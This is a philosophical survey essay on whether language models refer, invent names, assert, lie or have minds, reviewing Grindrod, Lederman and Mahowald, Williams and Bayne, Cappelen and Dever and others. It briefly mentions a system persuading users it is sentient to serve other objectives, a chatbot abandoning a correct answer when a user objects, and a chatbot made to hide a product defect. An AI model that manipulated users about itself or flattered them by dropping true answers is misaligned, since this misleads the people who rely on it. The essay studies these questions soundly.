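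Grindrod argues that language models are consumers. They have plainly stored the information that goes with names, since they can answer questions about the bearers and rephrase or expand their answers. Grindrod also cites a standard task in which a program labels the names in a sentence. In "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS", it should mark "Barbara" as a person, "UK" as a place and "NHS" as an organisation. Even early models such as BERT and GPT-2 gave promising results without special training for the task. Such coarse labels would be weak evidence by themselves, because a system could label the UK as a place and know nothing else about it, but current chatbots can say much more.

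On this account, the sceptics are partly right. Models use words with their ordinary reference, but they depend on people who have encountered the things the words stand for. Grindrod says that models are only ever consumers, which fits a model that handles only text. But a system that monitors a nest through a camera, tells the birds apart and records what each one does would meet many of Evans's requirements for producers.

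The weak point in Grindrod's account is that it drops Evans's requirement that a speaker show an intention to take part in one naming practice rather than another. Evans required this mainly because many names have several bearers. Without the intention, something else has to settle whether a chatbot's "Cambridge" refers to the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. Grindrod mentions Eliot Michaelson's "futurism", the view that later events can fix what a word referred to. On this view, if the chatbot goes on to describe the River Cam, "Cambridge" referred to the English city. But a reply may stop after one sentence, leaving no later text to consult. The user's earlier question seems a better guide to the reference, and models are good at following what users ask.

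### What sentences are for

Ruth Millikan's theory, the other one Grindrod uses, requires even less of a speaker's mind. On her view, people keep reproducing a linguistic form because it does something useful for both speakers and hearers, which she calls its stabilising function. The function of a declarative sentence, for example, is to give hearers true beliefs. If declarative sentences never did this, hearers would stop listening and speakers would stop producing them. A form can have its function even when it fails to perform it, as an umbrella left in a cupboard still has the function of keeping off rain.

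A form has meaning only if it has a function and performs it by corresponding to something. Umbrellas have a function but no meaning, because they don't work by corresponding to anything. A honeybee's dance sends other bees to nectar because features of the dance vary with the nectar's location. Similarly, a declarative sentence produces true beliefs by corresponding to a possible state of affairs, and that correspondence determines when the sentence is true.

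A particular "Madrid" has meaning if it belongs to the word's line of descent, which it does if the word's function is part of the reason it appeared. A "Madrid" that ants trace in sand does not meet this condition because the match is a coincidence. Grindrod thinks the output of a bigram model, which chooses each word based only on the one before it, probably doesn't either, because such a shallow analysis would miss why people use the words they do. A large language model has picked up many of the factors that led people to choose their words, and those factors affect its output.

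It is doubtful whether this makes the function explain the output in the right way. People shout "Fire!" because it makes others run. When a model writes the word, the function explains a pattern in old texts, the pattern explains the model's weights, and the weights explain the word. Grindrod accepts that this differs from the human case and suggests that models meet the condition in a non-human way. Post-training, which Grindrod calls marginal, offers a better answer and may be the best support for the argument from Millikan. Developers reward replies that inform readers, and people keep using chatbots that give such replies, so the benefit to hearers again helps explain the output.

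Neither theory yet explains words such as "that" and "here". Philosophers who deny that the speaker's intention determines what "that" refers to usually appeal to pointing, tone of voice or what both parties can see, and a chatbot has little or none of this. Grindrod leaves the problem open but favours Michaelson and Ethan Nowak's suggestion that one use of a word can have several meanings, including one that depends on the speaker's mind and one that is public. A chatbot's words might then have only a public meaning, which is close to Pepp's view.

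### Borg on conventional content

Millière and Buckner report that Borg grants models' sentences conventional content, because the models defer to the community that wrote the training text. But she denies that the models have original intentionality, which is aboutness that does not derive from the aboutness of something else. A map is about a town only because of the people who made it and read it, while a thought about the town seems to be about it without outside help. On Borg's view, a model's words are about things only in the derived way that a map is, and agency requires original intentionality.

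Borg's earlier point about conventions supports the first half of this view, because it distinguishes following a convention from founding one. The premise most open to attack is that a model can defer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that it can. Borg needs a notion of deference that requires only that the model's use of words match the community's and change with it. Koch's appeal to how developers design models would provide one.

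The claim that models lack original intentionality is harder to assess. Most of what people think about Aristotle also comes from others, so inheriting content does not by itself distinguish models from people. The difference would have to be that people also have some original content. Whether models have any depends on disputed theories of what gives internal states their content.

### Models as libraries

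The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls language models a "cultural technology", like printing presses or libraries, which pass on what people have written without having ideas of their own. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, turn this into a precise position called bibliotechnism, which holds that models are cultural technologies and have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

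If this is right, a model's text can have only derivative meaning. By definition, only agents can produce text with basic meaning, as an author does by writing "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Every printed copy inherits its meaning from the author's sentence, even if no one supervises the copying. If a page blows into a broken photocopier that starts running by accident, the copies still refer to Shakespeare.

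But most of what chatbots write is not copied. Lederman and Mahowald work up to this case through simpler machines. One copies single words at random from a collection of texts. Each word inherits its meaning, but the string is nearly always gibberish. Even if the machine happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the string would mean nothing, because its words came together by chance. The machine does not transmit the "glue" that words need to make a sentence.

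A different machine replaces each name in a sentence with another chosen at random. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might produce "Plato was born in 1564". That is false, so it must mean something, though perhaps nobody has written it before. The name came from one text and the rest of the sentence from another, and the machine reliably preserves the original grammar.

Grammar alone cannot unite the meanings of words into the meaning of a sentence, because "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical and makes no sense. Lederman and Mahowald propose that intelligibility is also needed. A string is intelligible in English if somebody could understand it in line with the conventions of English. A model transmits this property if intelligible training text leads it to produce intelligible text, and gibberish would have led it to produce gibberish. Language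 models meet both conditions of this rough test. So the words in a chatbot's new sentence get their meanings from earlier uses, and the sentence gets its unity from the intelligibility of the training text. An intelligible sentence need not be true, so a model's mistakes can still be meaningful.

The comparison with copying is the weakest part of this account. A photocopied "bat" means whatever its original meant, but a chatbot's "bat" has no single original, since training blended millions of uses into the weights, some about animals and others about cricket. "A bat is stuck in the window" is intelligible either way, so intelligibility can't determine which meaning the chatbot's word has. A defender would have to add that models also transmit finer features of their training text, such as the tendency of "bat" to mean the animal in discussions of caves. That seems true, but it makes models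 much less like photocopiers.

### Names that a model invents

Lederman and Mahowald raise a problem for the position they have defended. They told GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them, and give facts about them without revealing who it was. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. They think the name refers to Robespierre, though presumably nobody had used it for him before.

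Lederman and Mahowald's other case is meant to be stronger. A model draws a new picture out of text characters, names its parts and then describes it. Suppose it draws a castle from slashes and vertical bars, calls the left tower "Bram" and the right tower "Odo", and writes that Bram is taller than Odo. If the left tower is taller, the sentence seems true. Yet nothing in the training text could have connected "Bram" with a tower that did not exist until the model drew it. Lederman and Mahowald expected that models would be able to do this, and they discuss what would follow if models could. The ability is no longer unusual, since software-writing agents constantly name files and functions they have just created.

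All three positions have trouble explaining how a new name like "Bram" could refer. According to bibliotechnism, reference is inherited, but a new name has no original to inherit it from. Borg's deference requires a community that already uses the name. If models are only consumers, as Grindrod says, they cannot start a naming practice, and on Millikan's theory a new name has no line of descent.

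Perhaps somebody else's intentions give the name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four places where these could enter:

- The people who gave feedback in post-training might supply them. But models without such training also produce text that seems meaningful, and could probably do the task well enough.
- The developers might supply them, much as a thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has ever thought about because its makers meant its numbers to stand for temperatures. But suppose that one team builds a model to measure the probability of sentences and another team builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second model's names referred.
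- The user might intend the name to refer to whatever the surrounding text describes. But if a machine fed the model random prompts, and one of them happened to be the prompt about a historical person, "Marion Starlight" would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- Readers might supply them, as in an earlier theory by Cappelen and Dever on which the right interpretation of a text is the one that gives its reader the most knowledge. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising reply. But suppose that frogs evolved to make a noise like "rain" only on nights before rain. People could learn about the weather from the noise, though it would not be a word of English.

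Each of these counterexamples is aimed at a theory on which every new name gets its reference from the same source. A defender of bibliotechnism could say that the user's intentions determine what a name refers to in an ordinary conversation, and the developers' intentions determine it when the prompt is random. Refuting this would require a case with no relevant intentions, such as a random prompt to a model that nobody built for conversation. Intuitions about what "Marion Starlight" refers to in such a case are too weak to be much evidence.

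If models have intentions, the problem disappears. On the standard theory, people introduce a name by intending it to refer to a particular thing, and a model could name a tower in the same way. This is what pushes Lederman and Mahowald towards granting models attitudes, at least on interpretationism, which ascribes attitudes to any system whose behaviour they explain well. Their conclusion is modest: the new names are some evidence that models have attitudes as interpretationists understand them. Let $A$ be the hypothesis that models have attitudes and $R$ the claim that their new names refer. The strength of the evidence is the first fraction on the right:

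$$\frac{P(A \mid R)}{P(\text{not } A \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid A)}{P(R \mid \text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)}$$

Someone who thinks that $R$ is 90% likely if models have attitudes and 30% likely if they don't should triple their odds that models have attitudes on learning that $R$ is true. But people have to judge from the text whether $R$ is true, that is, whether the model's invented names refer, and a sceptic can reject their judgement. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with a version of bibliotechnism that treats most of a model's text, but not its invented names, as meaningful. And if a theory without attitudes also predicts that the names refer, the ratio of the two probabilities falls towards one, and $R$ gives little or no evidence of attitudes.

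Pepp offers the beginnings of such a theory, since she denies that reference needs a speaker's intention and holds that a model's meaning comes wholly from the language it uses. English does not contain the name "Bram", but it has ways of introducing names. "Call the left tower Bram" attaches a name to whatever "the left tower" picks out. If a model's old words have their ordinary meaning, as all the intermediate positions say, this sentence should do its ordinary job. The new name would then inherit its reference indirectly, through the words that introduce it. Millikan's bees suggest the same thing. A dance can direct bees to flowers that no bee has danced about before, because the function belongs to the system of dances and not to each dance.

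Marion Starlight is a harder case, the reverse of Lederman and Mahowald's ranking. Nothing in the text identifies the person named, and much of the description also fits Louis de Saint-Just, who served on the same committee as Robespierre and died on the same day. If the name refers to one of them and not the other, the most likely explanation is that a state inside the model stood for Robespierre and guided what it wrote. Researchers could look for such a state with the method that Lindsey and colleagues used to find the step from Dallas to Texas. Such a state would come close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call an implicit intention. But the model may have had no state that stood for a particular person, in which case it is doubtful that the name refers at all.

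### What it takes to assert something

A person who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone produces a meaningful, true sentence without asserting anything. So a chatbot's "Madrid" could name Madrid without the chatbot asserting that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Philosophers disagree about what else an assertion requires, and *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024) sets out what the main accounts imply for chatbots.

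According to some accounts, to assert something is to express a belief. The speaker need not have the belief, since liars make assertions, but must be able to believe or disbelieve what it says. Grice's version also requires three intentions. Someone who tells a friend that the shop is shut intends the friend to believe it, to recognise that intention, and to believe it partly because of that recognition. A chatbot without beliefs or intentions cannot meet these conditions, and one with simple beliefs and intentions might still fail Grice's, which require thoughts about the other person's thoughts.

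Other philosophers think that to assert something is to take on a commitment. Speakers who claim that Madrid is the capital of Spain are expected to defend the claim with reasons if someone challenges it, not to contradict it a moment later, and to withdraw it if it turns out to be unfounded. Williams and Bayne observe that advanced chatbots do all of this to an impressive degree. But a chatbot might behave like a committed speaker without being committed. If it drops a correct answer as soon as the user objects, for example, it is unclear what it was committed to.

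Another view is that assertion is defined by a rule, as chess is. Candidates for the rule include asserting only what one knows, only what one justifiably believes and only what is true. Nobody can play chess where its rules are not in force, so a chatbot can assert only if the rule of assertion applies to it. A broken thermometer gives wrong readings but doesn't violate any rule. Whether a chatbot that writes "Sydney" is more like a broken thermometer or a careless speaker depends on what makes the rule apply. If the speaker has to understand the rule, or accept it on purpose, this view raises questions about minds again.

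Chatbots most easily count as making assertions on accounts based on function. These accounts define an assertion as an utterance whose function is to be true or to give hearers true beliefs. Williams and Bayne report that Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue in *AI Assertion* that suitable post-training gives a model's sentences a "descriptive function" of this kind, which a base model's sentences may lack.

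Williams and Bayne add that chatbots seem to do different things with the same words. People complain when a chatbot invents a court case in a legal memo but not in a short story. Calling the invention in the memo a hallucination assumes that the chatbot presented it as fact. The outputs do differ, though part of the difference may lie in how people talk about them. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that the verb in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" already casts ChatGPT as an intentional speaker.

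### Sanctions and interests

Butlin and Viebahn argue that a descriptive function is not enough, because the rules of assertion are in force only for speakers whom others can sanction for breaking them. In Williams and Bayne's account of the paper, sanctioning requires that other people keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users do keep track of how reliable chatbots are. Post-training may make some models sensitive to this, since people's judgements of credibility shape how the models behave. But losing credibility can be bad only for something with interests, and Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots have any. They suggest that a chatbot would probably have to be conscious or care about something to have interests.

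They support the last condition with the example of a thermometer that has a button people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its reliability and it responds, but it still doesn't assert that it is 20 degrees. That is surely right, but the thermometer lacks many things besides interests. It cannot give a reason for a reading, notice that two readings conflict, or take one back when somebody explains why it must be wrong. A chatbot can do all of these. The example therefore shows that the first two conditions are too weak, but not that interests are what is missing.

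Reto Gubelmann (2024) goes further and denies that language models perform speech acts of any kind. According to Williams and Bayne, he appeals to the models' lack of intentions and also stresses that they have no interests of their own. The argument from intentions is that a speech act is something a speaker does on purpose, and models do nothing on purpose. Anyone who grants models even implicit intentions can reject this argument.

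### Quasi-assertion and respect

Someone could accept that assertion requires beliefs and intentions but argue that lacking them doesn't matter. An airport employee announces a gate change over a loudspeaker, and the next day a computer makes the same announcement. Passengers seem to learn the new gate in the same way both times. On this view, even if the computer's announcement is only a "quasi-assertion", it passes on knowledge just as well.

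Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, answers that quasi-assertion does not pass on knowledge in the way that assertion does. The argument has six steps:

1. Being a cooperative speaker requires having discursive respect for the other person, which is a disposition to give that person's conversational goal proper weight in deciding what to say, and to act accordingly.
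2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. Making an assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful assertions do.
5. That ability requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
6. Therefore present-day language models cannot make assertions.

Premise 1 states only a requirement on cooperative speech, though Almotahari suspects that cooperation and discursive respect are the same thing. If quasi-assertion depends on cooperation, then models cannot quasi-assert either. Otherwise, quasi-assertion passes on knowledge in a different way, perhaps more as a reliable clock does.

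Almotahari supports premise 2 with a moral argument. When two people work on something together and one respects the other as a partner, the other ought to return that respect, or else is "mooching". So if chatbots had discursive respect for their users, users would owe them the same. Almotahari thinks that users owe chatbots no such respect, and concludes that chatbots don't have it for their users.

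This is one of the few arguments about language that depend on moral status, and that is its weakest point. Returning discursive respect means giving proper weight to the partner's conversational goal. If a chatbot's only goal is to be helpful, users do this by asking a clear question, and it isn't absurd to say they should. Almotahari could reply that respect between partners involves a weightier moral standing. But then cooperative speech doesn't obviously require such respect, since a speaker can be relevant, informative and truthful by giving the listener's goals the right weight. Premises 1 and 2 are each plausible on some reading of "discursive respect", but it is hard to find one reading that makes both plausible.

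### Between asserting and not asserting

Williams and Bayne take both sides seriously and look for a position in between. One candidate is Philip Nickel's 2013 proposal that machines assert on behalf of others. If a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, the request is his even though she does the talking. Likewise, when an airline puts a chatbot on its website to explain refunds, it is natural to treat the answers as the airline's own assertions. Williams and Bayne object that such cases have a clear principal, the person who speaks through someone else. This is a serious difficulty for applying the proposal to a general chatbot. The company that runs it never considered the sentence about Madrid, and the user who asked for the sentence can't be the one asserting it. Williams and Bayne also reject fictionalism, the view that talk of a chatbot's assertions is part of something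 like a game of make-believe.

Children don't go from babbling to full assertion in one step, so there must be a stage in between, which Williams and Bayne call proto-assertion. They put chatbots in the same category, as borderline cases of speakers that can assert. This explains why both sides have good arguments, since a borderline case meets some of the conditions for assertion and not others. But children usually become full speakers, and adults talk to them partly with that in mind. Putting chatbots in this category doesn't imply that they are becoming full speakers too.

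Cappelen and Dever had suggested earlier that the theories are at fault because they are modelled too closely on human communication. Williams and Bayne reply that nobody has yet produced the revised theory or shown that it is better. Full realists also raise the opposite worry, that a position is unstable if it accepts that a chatbot answers questions but denies that the chatbot knows anything.

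Lying and promising are harder for a chatbot than asserting. To lie is, roughly, to assert what one believes to be false, so any position that denies that models have beliefs also implies that they cannot lie, however misleading their sentences are. If a company instructs its chatbot to hide a defect in a product, the company may be lying through it. A promise does not obviously require a belief, but it binds the speaker to do something later. When a chatbot writes that it will send a reminder on Friday, the software around it may well send one. It is less clear what the promise would bind, because the conversation will be over by then, the same weights are answering millions of other people, and the user will complain to the company if no reminder arrives.

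Most of these authors discuss only one or two of the five abilities in the table. An asterisk marks an entry that a position's defenders haven't argued for, but that follows from the position or fits it best.

| Position | Refer | Coin a name | Assert | Lie | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye: no meaning without intentions | No | No* | No | No* | No* |
| Grindrod: models as users of an existing language | Yes, as a consumer | Not as a consumer* | Left open | Not without beliefs* | Left open |
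| Borg: conventional content by deference | Its words do | Only with an addition to the view* | Doubtful* | No* | Doubtful* |
| Bibliotechnism | Its words do, by inheritance | Only through some person's intentions | No* | No* | No* |
| Lederman and Mahowald's alternative: models with attitudes | Yes | Yes | Possible* | Possible* | Possible* |
| Pepp: meaning from the language alone | Its words do | If the language provides the means* | Left open | Not without beliefs* | Left open |
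| Butlin and Viebahn: assertion requires interests | Its words can* | Left open | Not yet | Not yet* | Not yet* |
| Williams and Bayne: proto-assertion | Left open | Left open | In part | At most in part* | Left open |
| Almotahari: assertion requires respect | In doubt | In doubt* | No | No* | No* |
| Cappelen and Dever: full realism | Yes | Yes* | Yes | Yes* | Yes* |

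## The argument for full realism

Most intermediate theorists allow that a chatbot's answer "Madrid" can be true without concluding that the chatbot believes anything. Cappelen and Dever go further. Their Whole Hog Thesis is that language models have the full range of linguistic and mental capacities, including meaningful speech, knowledge, belief, desire, reasoning, plans and action. They defend these claims together, rather than starting with a smaller one such as belief, because they think each makes the others more credible. For example, beliefs help to guide action, so it is easier to argue that a system has beliefs if it also acts.

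### From one answer to a mind

The argument has two premises. The Observation Premise is that models understand and answer questions, which people can tell by talking to them. The Holistic Network Premise is that mental features are connected, so anything that has a few of them probably has many. The second premise consists of seven links, which the table applies to Claude's answer about Spain.

| Link | What it says | Applied to "Madrid" |
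|---|---|---|
| Understanding to meanings | Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean and how they combine | Claude knows what "capital" and "Spain" mean |
| Answers to knowledge | Anything that reliably gives correct answers to varied questions on a topic knows things about it | Claude knows that Madrid is the capital |
| Knowledge to belief | Anything that knows something also believes it | Claude believes that Madrid is the capital |
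| Answering to action | Answering is a speech act, and speech acts are actions | Claude did something by replying |
| Action to intention | Anything that acts has intentions that set the action's goal and shape it | Claude intended to tell the user the capital |
| Intention to goals | Anything that has intentions has the goal of realising them | Claude has the goal of informing the user |
| Goals and answers to reasoning | Anything that can choose actions to suit its goals, and answers to suit questions, can reason | Claude can reason about what is true and what to say |

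The second link requires reliable answers to a variety of questions, so one correct answer is not enough. Claude meets this condition by going on to recommend the Prado and explain what tapas are. The thesis also says that models desire things, but none of the links mentions desire, and the closest concept they mention is goals.

Cappelen and Dever expect three kinds of opponent. A reductionist rejects the argument at the start and holds that models don't understand or answer anything. An atomist agrees that Claude answered the question but denies that this implies knowledge, belief or intention. A humanist accepts that answering generally implies such states but thinks that models are too unlike people to have them. Humanists can then either conclude that Claude didn't really answer or say that the implication doesn't hold in so unusual a case.

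Many eliminativists are reductionists in this sense. Intermediate theorists come closest to atomism, but most grant less than the atomist does. For instance, Stone and Stojnić argue that Claude's sentence is meaningful without assuming that Claude understood the question. Realists therefore need to defend the Observation Premise against intermediate theorists too.

### People as detectors of minds

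Cappelen and Dever don't think that the Observation Premise needs an argument. People ask Claude a question, get an answer and can see that it has answered. For those who don't find this obvious, they offer an argument in five steps:

1. People are excellent detectors of mental states and intentional actions, so a judgement they make by using this ability is strong evidence.
2. Many people who have used language models judge in this way that the models say things, believe things and act intentionally.
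3. So there is a vast amount of strong evidence that models do these things.
4. Given a vast amount of strong evidence for a claim, and none against it, people should believe the claim.
5. So, unless there is evidence against it, people should believe that models say things, believe things and act intentionally.

To support the first step, they point out that people almost never decide that a pavement has beliefs or that a neighbour has none. They think people are more likely to be wrong about whether a bird is a robin than about whether it has a mind, and estimate that people judge correctly whether something has a mind well over 99% of the time. For the second step, they cite how journalists, researchers and ordinary users talk, as well as a study by Cheng and colleagues of more than 600,000 research papers and thousands of news articles. The study found that human-like descriptions of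 technology were becoming more common, and that they were most common in papers on language models.

An obvious objection is that some users felt understood by ELIZA, a chatbot Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s that used simple rules to turn what people typed into replies. Cappelen and Dever answer that the illusion didn't last. In one transcript, a company vice-president who thought he was typing to a person received four sentences from ELIZA before writing "this is ridiculous" and asking to talk directly. They claim only that considered judgements are reliable, and these take some time and exposure. People have now talked to chatbots for far longer than anybody talked to ELIZA, and the impression that they are talking to a mind has lasted.

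Freire and colleagues question this reply because models can become less accurate over long conversations, so more exposure doesn't always strengthen the impression. They add that even if a model does stay consistent, this doesn't show that its users are right, since a better chatbot might simply produce a stronger ELIZA effect. They also describe a theory from the psychology of religion that people evolved to err towards false alarms when detecting agents, because fleeing from a bush does less harm than overlooking a predator.

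Considered judgements about chatbots can also conflict. In Undark's *The Ethical Puzzle of Sentient AI* (2023), the philosopher Jonathan Birch recalls Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's language model was sentient, or able to feel. Lemoine was an expert, and the system produced only text, but most other experts disagreed with him, so either he or they were wrong. The case concerns feeling, which Cappelen and Dever leave out of their argument, but it shows that experts can disagree about a fluent machine's mental states.

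A more serious problem with the 99% success rate is that people achieved it on easy cases, such as telling humans and dogs from trees and refrigerators. Before chatbots, nothing without a mind could hold a long conversation, so the rate may not carry over to systems that can. Cappelen and Dever consider a similar worry, that people may be detecting other people, who happen to have minds, rather than detecting minds. They reply that audiences readily attribute thoughts to fictional creatures with very strange bodies. This suggests that people go by behaviour rather than appearance, but it doesn't show that they do so accurately, because the author of a story decides which characters have minds.

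### Starting without a theory

Cappelen and Dever think it is almost always a mistake to work out what understanding is first and then check whether models have it, a method they call "The Reverse". Biologists studied frogs without first having a theory of what makes something a frog, and they could still argue about whether it is genes, ancestry or the ability to interbreed. To find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin, one gets some Mandarin speakers to talk to her. If aliens landed and told jokes in English, people could tell that they spoke it without dissecting them. People can also see that a humanoid robot walks, and so discover that walking doesn't require muscles.

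Cappelen and Dever are right that a sceptic can't demand a finished theory, since nobody has one for humans either. But observation can settle more in some of their examples than in others. Walking is a way of moving, so a robot that moves in the right way is walking. Cappelen and Dever deny that understanding is just a way of talking, and accept that something could talk perfectly well without understanding. So it matters what else could produce the talk. A shopper who learns that a shop sells wax fruit has reason to doubt that the apple in its window is real, even without a theory of apples.

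Cappelen and Dever also consider whether their starting point begs the question. Someone trying to convince doubters that there is a monster in Loch Ness can't cite sightings of it, because anyone who doubts that the monster exists will also doubt that anyone has seen it. Reports of sightings would be fairer evidence. Cappelen and Dever reply that their five-step argument starts from reactions people have before adopting any theory. That is fairer, but it makes the reactions like the reports, because everyone can agree that they exist and still disagree about what causes them.

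### Loose talk and pretence

A sceptic could deny that people really judge that chatbots understand them. Perhaps they are speaking loosely, as when they say that dinner will be ready in an hour and mean roughly an hour. Cappelen and Dever propose several tests:

- People who say that their refrigerator is angry will take it back if someone asks whether refrigerators can be angry. People who say that ChatGPT found the error in their code will stand by it and add details.
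- Loose talk allows words such as "roughly" and "exactly". Dinner can be ready in roughly an hour, but it is odd to say that Claude roughly answered, unless this means that it gave a vague answer.
- One can say that Simon answered the question and so did Claude. If "answered" were loose for Claude, it would have to be loose for Simon as well.
- An hour is close to 55 minutes on a scale of time. There is no similar scale that shows what comes close to answering.
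- People who speak loosely can usually state the precise truth instead. Hardly anyone has a precise alternative to "Claude answered".

The philosopher Fintan Mallory has suggested instead that users treat a chatbot's text as a prop in a game of make-believe, as children might treat a leaf as a teacup. The text "Madrid is the capital of Spain" then makes it true in the game that the chatbot has said so. Cappelen and Dever object that people normally know when they are pretending, can stop, and can change the rules. If a stick breaks in a pretend sword fight, the children may decide whether the sword broke too. Users of a chatbot never decide that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" counts as a question about films.

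Shanahan and colleagues instead attribute the pretence to the model, and suggest that a chatbot plays the role of a character. Cappelen and Dever reply that this does not avoid attributing a mind to the model, because playing a role requires a plan and beliefs about how the character would behave.

These arguments make it likely that people mean what they say, but the tests don't show what they are committed to by saying it. A driver who says that the satnav told her to turn left will stand by it if questioned, and will add that it said so twice. She can say that her passenger told her to turn left and so did the satnav, and it would be odd to say that the satnav roughly told her. Yet she needn't think that it has a mind, because "told" and "answered" have an ordinary, literal use for anything that supplies information in words. The tests are more useful for "understood", which people would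 be less willing to defend for a satnav, but even there they show only that users are sincere. Sincere users can all be wrong, as Cappelen and Dever accept, though they think it unlikely on such a scale.

### The gaming problem

A widespread mistake would be less surprising if it had a cause, and the way developers make chatbots is a plausible one. Birch and the philosopher Kristin Andrews call this the gaming problem in an essay on sentience reprinted by York University's news site, YFile (2023). A model learns from text full of descriptions of feelings that people would ordinarily believe. When it imitates this text, it will tend to produce believable descriptions too, whether or not it feels anything, and this requires no intention to deceive. Andrews and Birch conclude that such descriptions lose their value as evidence.

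According to a passage quoted in LSE (2023), a system that isn't sentient might still try to persuade users that it is, because doing so could serve many other objectives. Post-training makes such persuasion even weaker evidence of sentience, because raters may prefer a chatbot that seems to take an interest in them.

The same reasoning applies to understanding. Let $U$ be the hypothesis that a system understands its users, and $S$ the usual signs of understanding in conversation. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

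$$\frac{P(S \mid U)}{P(S \mid \text{not } U)}$$

Suppose the probability that something shows the signs of understanding, if it does understand, is 0.99. Among people and refrigerators, things that don't understand almost never show the signs, so the probability for them might be 0.01. The ratio is then 99, and someone who starts out undecided should become 99% confident that a thing showing the signs understands. If developers have trained a system to show the signs, the second probability might be 0.9. The ratio falls to 1.1, and the same person should be only 52% confident. The number of users who have the impression that the system understands makes no difference if the same cause explains all their impressions. For example, the moon looks bigger near the horizon to billions of people because they are all subject to the same illusion.

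How likely a system is to show a sign of understanding without having any depends on the sign. "I see what you mean" is easy to write without understanding, so it is almost worthless as evidence from a system that has read the phrase many thousands of times. Finding the mistake in a new computer program is better evidence, because the corrected program has to run, and imitating the style of someone who has found the mistake would not make it run. The gaming problem is therefore most serious for what chatbots say about themselves and least serious for work that somebody can check.

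### When is a causal history a reason for doubt?

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine arguments that use a model's history, or the mechanism that produces its text, to cast doubt on whether it has a mind. Some are meant to show that a mental state is superfluous, for example that models can describe pain because they learned from descriptions of pain, so there is no need to suppose they feel any. In others, the history is supposed to rule the mental state out. Bender and colleagues, for instance, argued in the stochastic parrots paper that a model's text can't express communicative intent, because training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener.

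An argument that a mental explanation is superfluous must show that the alternative explanation competes with it, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and that the alternative is better. Grzankowski and colleagues think that many such arguments fail to show the first. An account of someone's nerve cells doesn't usually rule out an account of their reasons, and "it's multiplying matrices" doesn't rule out "it's reasoning". "It learned to predict the next token" doesn't rule out reasoning either, because a model may have learned to reason by learning to predict. For example, predicting what follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can itself be a task in logic.

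The second test concerns an explanation's predictions as well as its simplicity. Saying that a model predicts tokens assumes less than attributing mental states to it, but fits anything the model writes, so it yields no specific predictions. Suppose a model passes the Sally-Anne test, in which it must say where a character will look for an object that someone moved while she was away. If the model can work out what others believe, it should also do well on quite different stories about false beliefs, whereas if it has learned only a superficial pattern, it should fail when the details change. Both hypotheses are compatible with the model having been trained to predict tokens, so knowing how it was trained doesn't show which is correct.

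Some sceptics argue that a model's history excludes a mind. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that sceptics have to show both that models lack the relevant history or ability and that a mind requires it. Post-training may well teach a model about its users' intentions, since it rewards the model for replies that people prefer. Grzankowski and colleagues concede, however, that training on people's reports of experience is plausibly a complete and competing explanation of why models produce such reports.

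This is a good answer to the claim that training leaves no room for a mind. It is less effective against the gaming problem, which arises even if the two explanations are compatible. A student who saw the exam paper in advance may still know the subject, but her mark no longer shows it. In the same way, training could have given a model real understanding while making its fluent conversation poor evidence of it. Researchers can get better evidence by setting problems the model hasn't met, or by looking inside it for the states that produce its outputs, as in the experiments on Othello and on the capital of Texas.

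Cappelen and Dever make little use of the second method. They argue that finding a representation inside a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a thought. It isn't necessary, because people might follow grammatical rules through rough habits that other speakers have corrected, in which case nobody would find the rules in their heads. It isn't sufficient, because a pattern needs something to give it content. If nerve cells in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever someone thought about Aristotle, that wouldn't mean the person was thinking about Argentina.

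Both points are sound, but the second is mainly a criticism of researchers who label a part of a model by looking at what activates it. Interventions like the one that swapped Texas for California provide better evidence, because they show how the model uses a feature. They don't prove what the feature is about, but training on human conversation can't easily make their results misleading. Cappelen and Dever set this evidence aside, and so give up one of the best available replies to the gaming problem.

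### A more modest realism

Grzankowski and colleagues defend modest inflationism, a weaker view than the Whole Hog Thesis. They also start from the fact that people readily attribute minds to chatbots, but they treat these judgements mainly as evidence about what words such as "belief" mean, whereas Cappelen and Dever treat them as evidence about the models. A biologist who wants to know what plants are should look for a natural group that includes most of what people call plants, though kelp may turn out not to belong. Similarly, if people widely apply "belief" to chatbots, anyone who claims they are all mistaken needs to explain why.

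Grzankowski and colleagues then divide mental states by how much each one requires. Consciousness may require a richly integrated mind that feels things, so they urge caution about attributing it to models. Belief may require much less. According to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, to believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain is to have an internal state with that content, which can be true or false and which combines with desires to cause behaviour in the usual way. If a model has such a state, they think one may say it believes this, provided one specifies that "belief" is meant in Fodor's sense.

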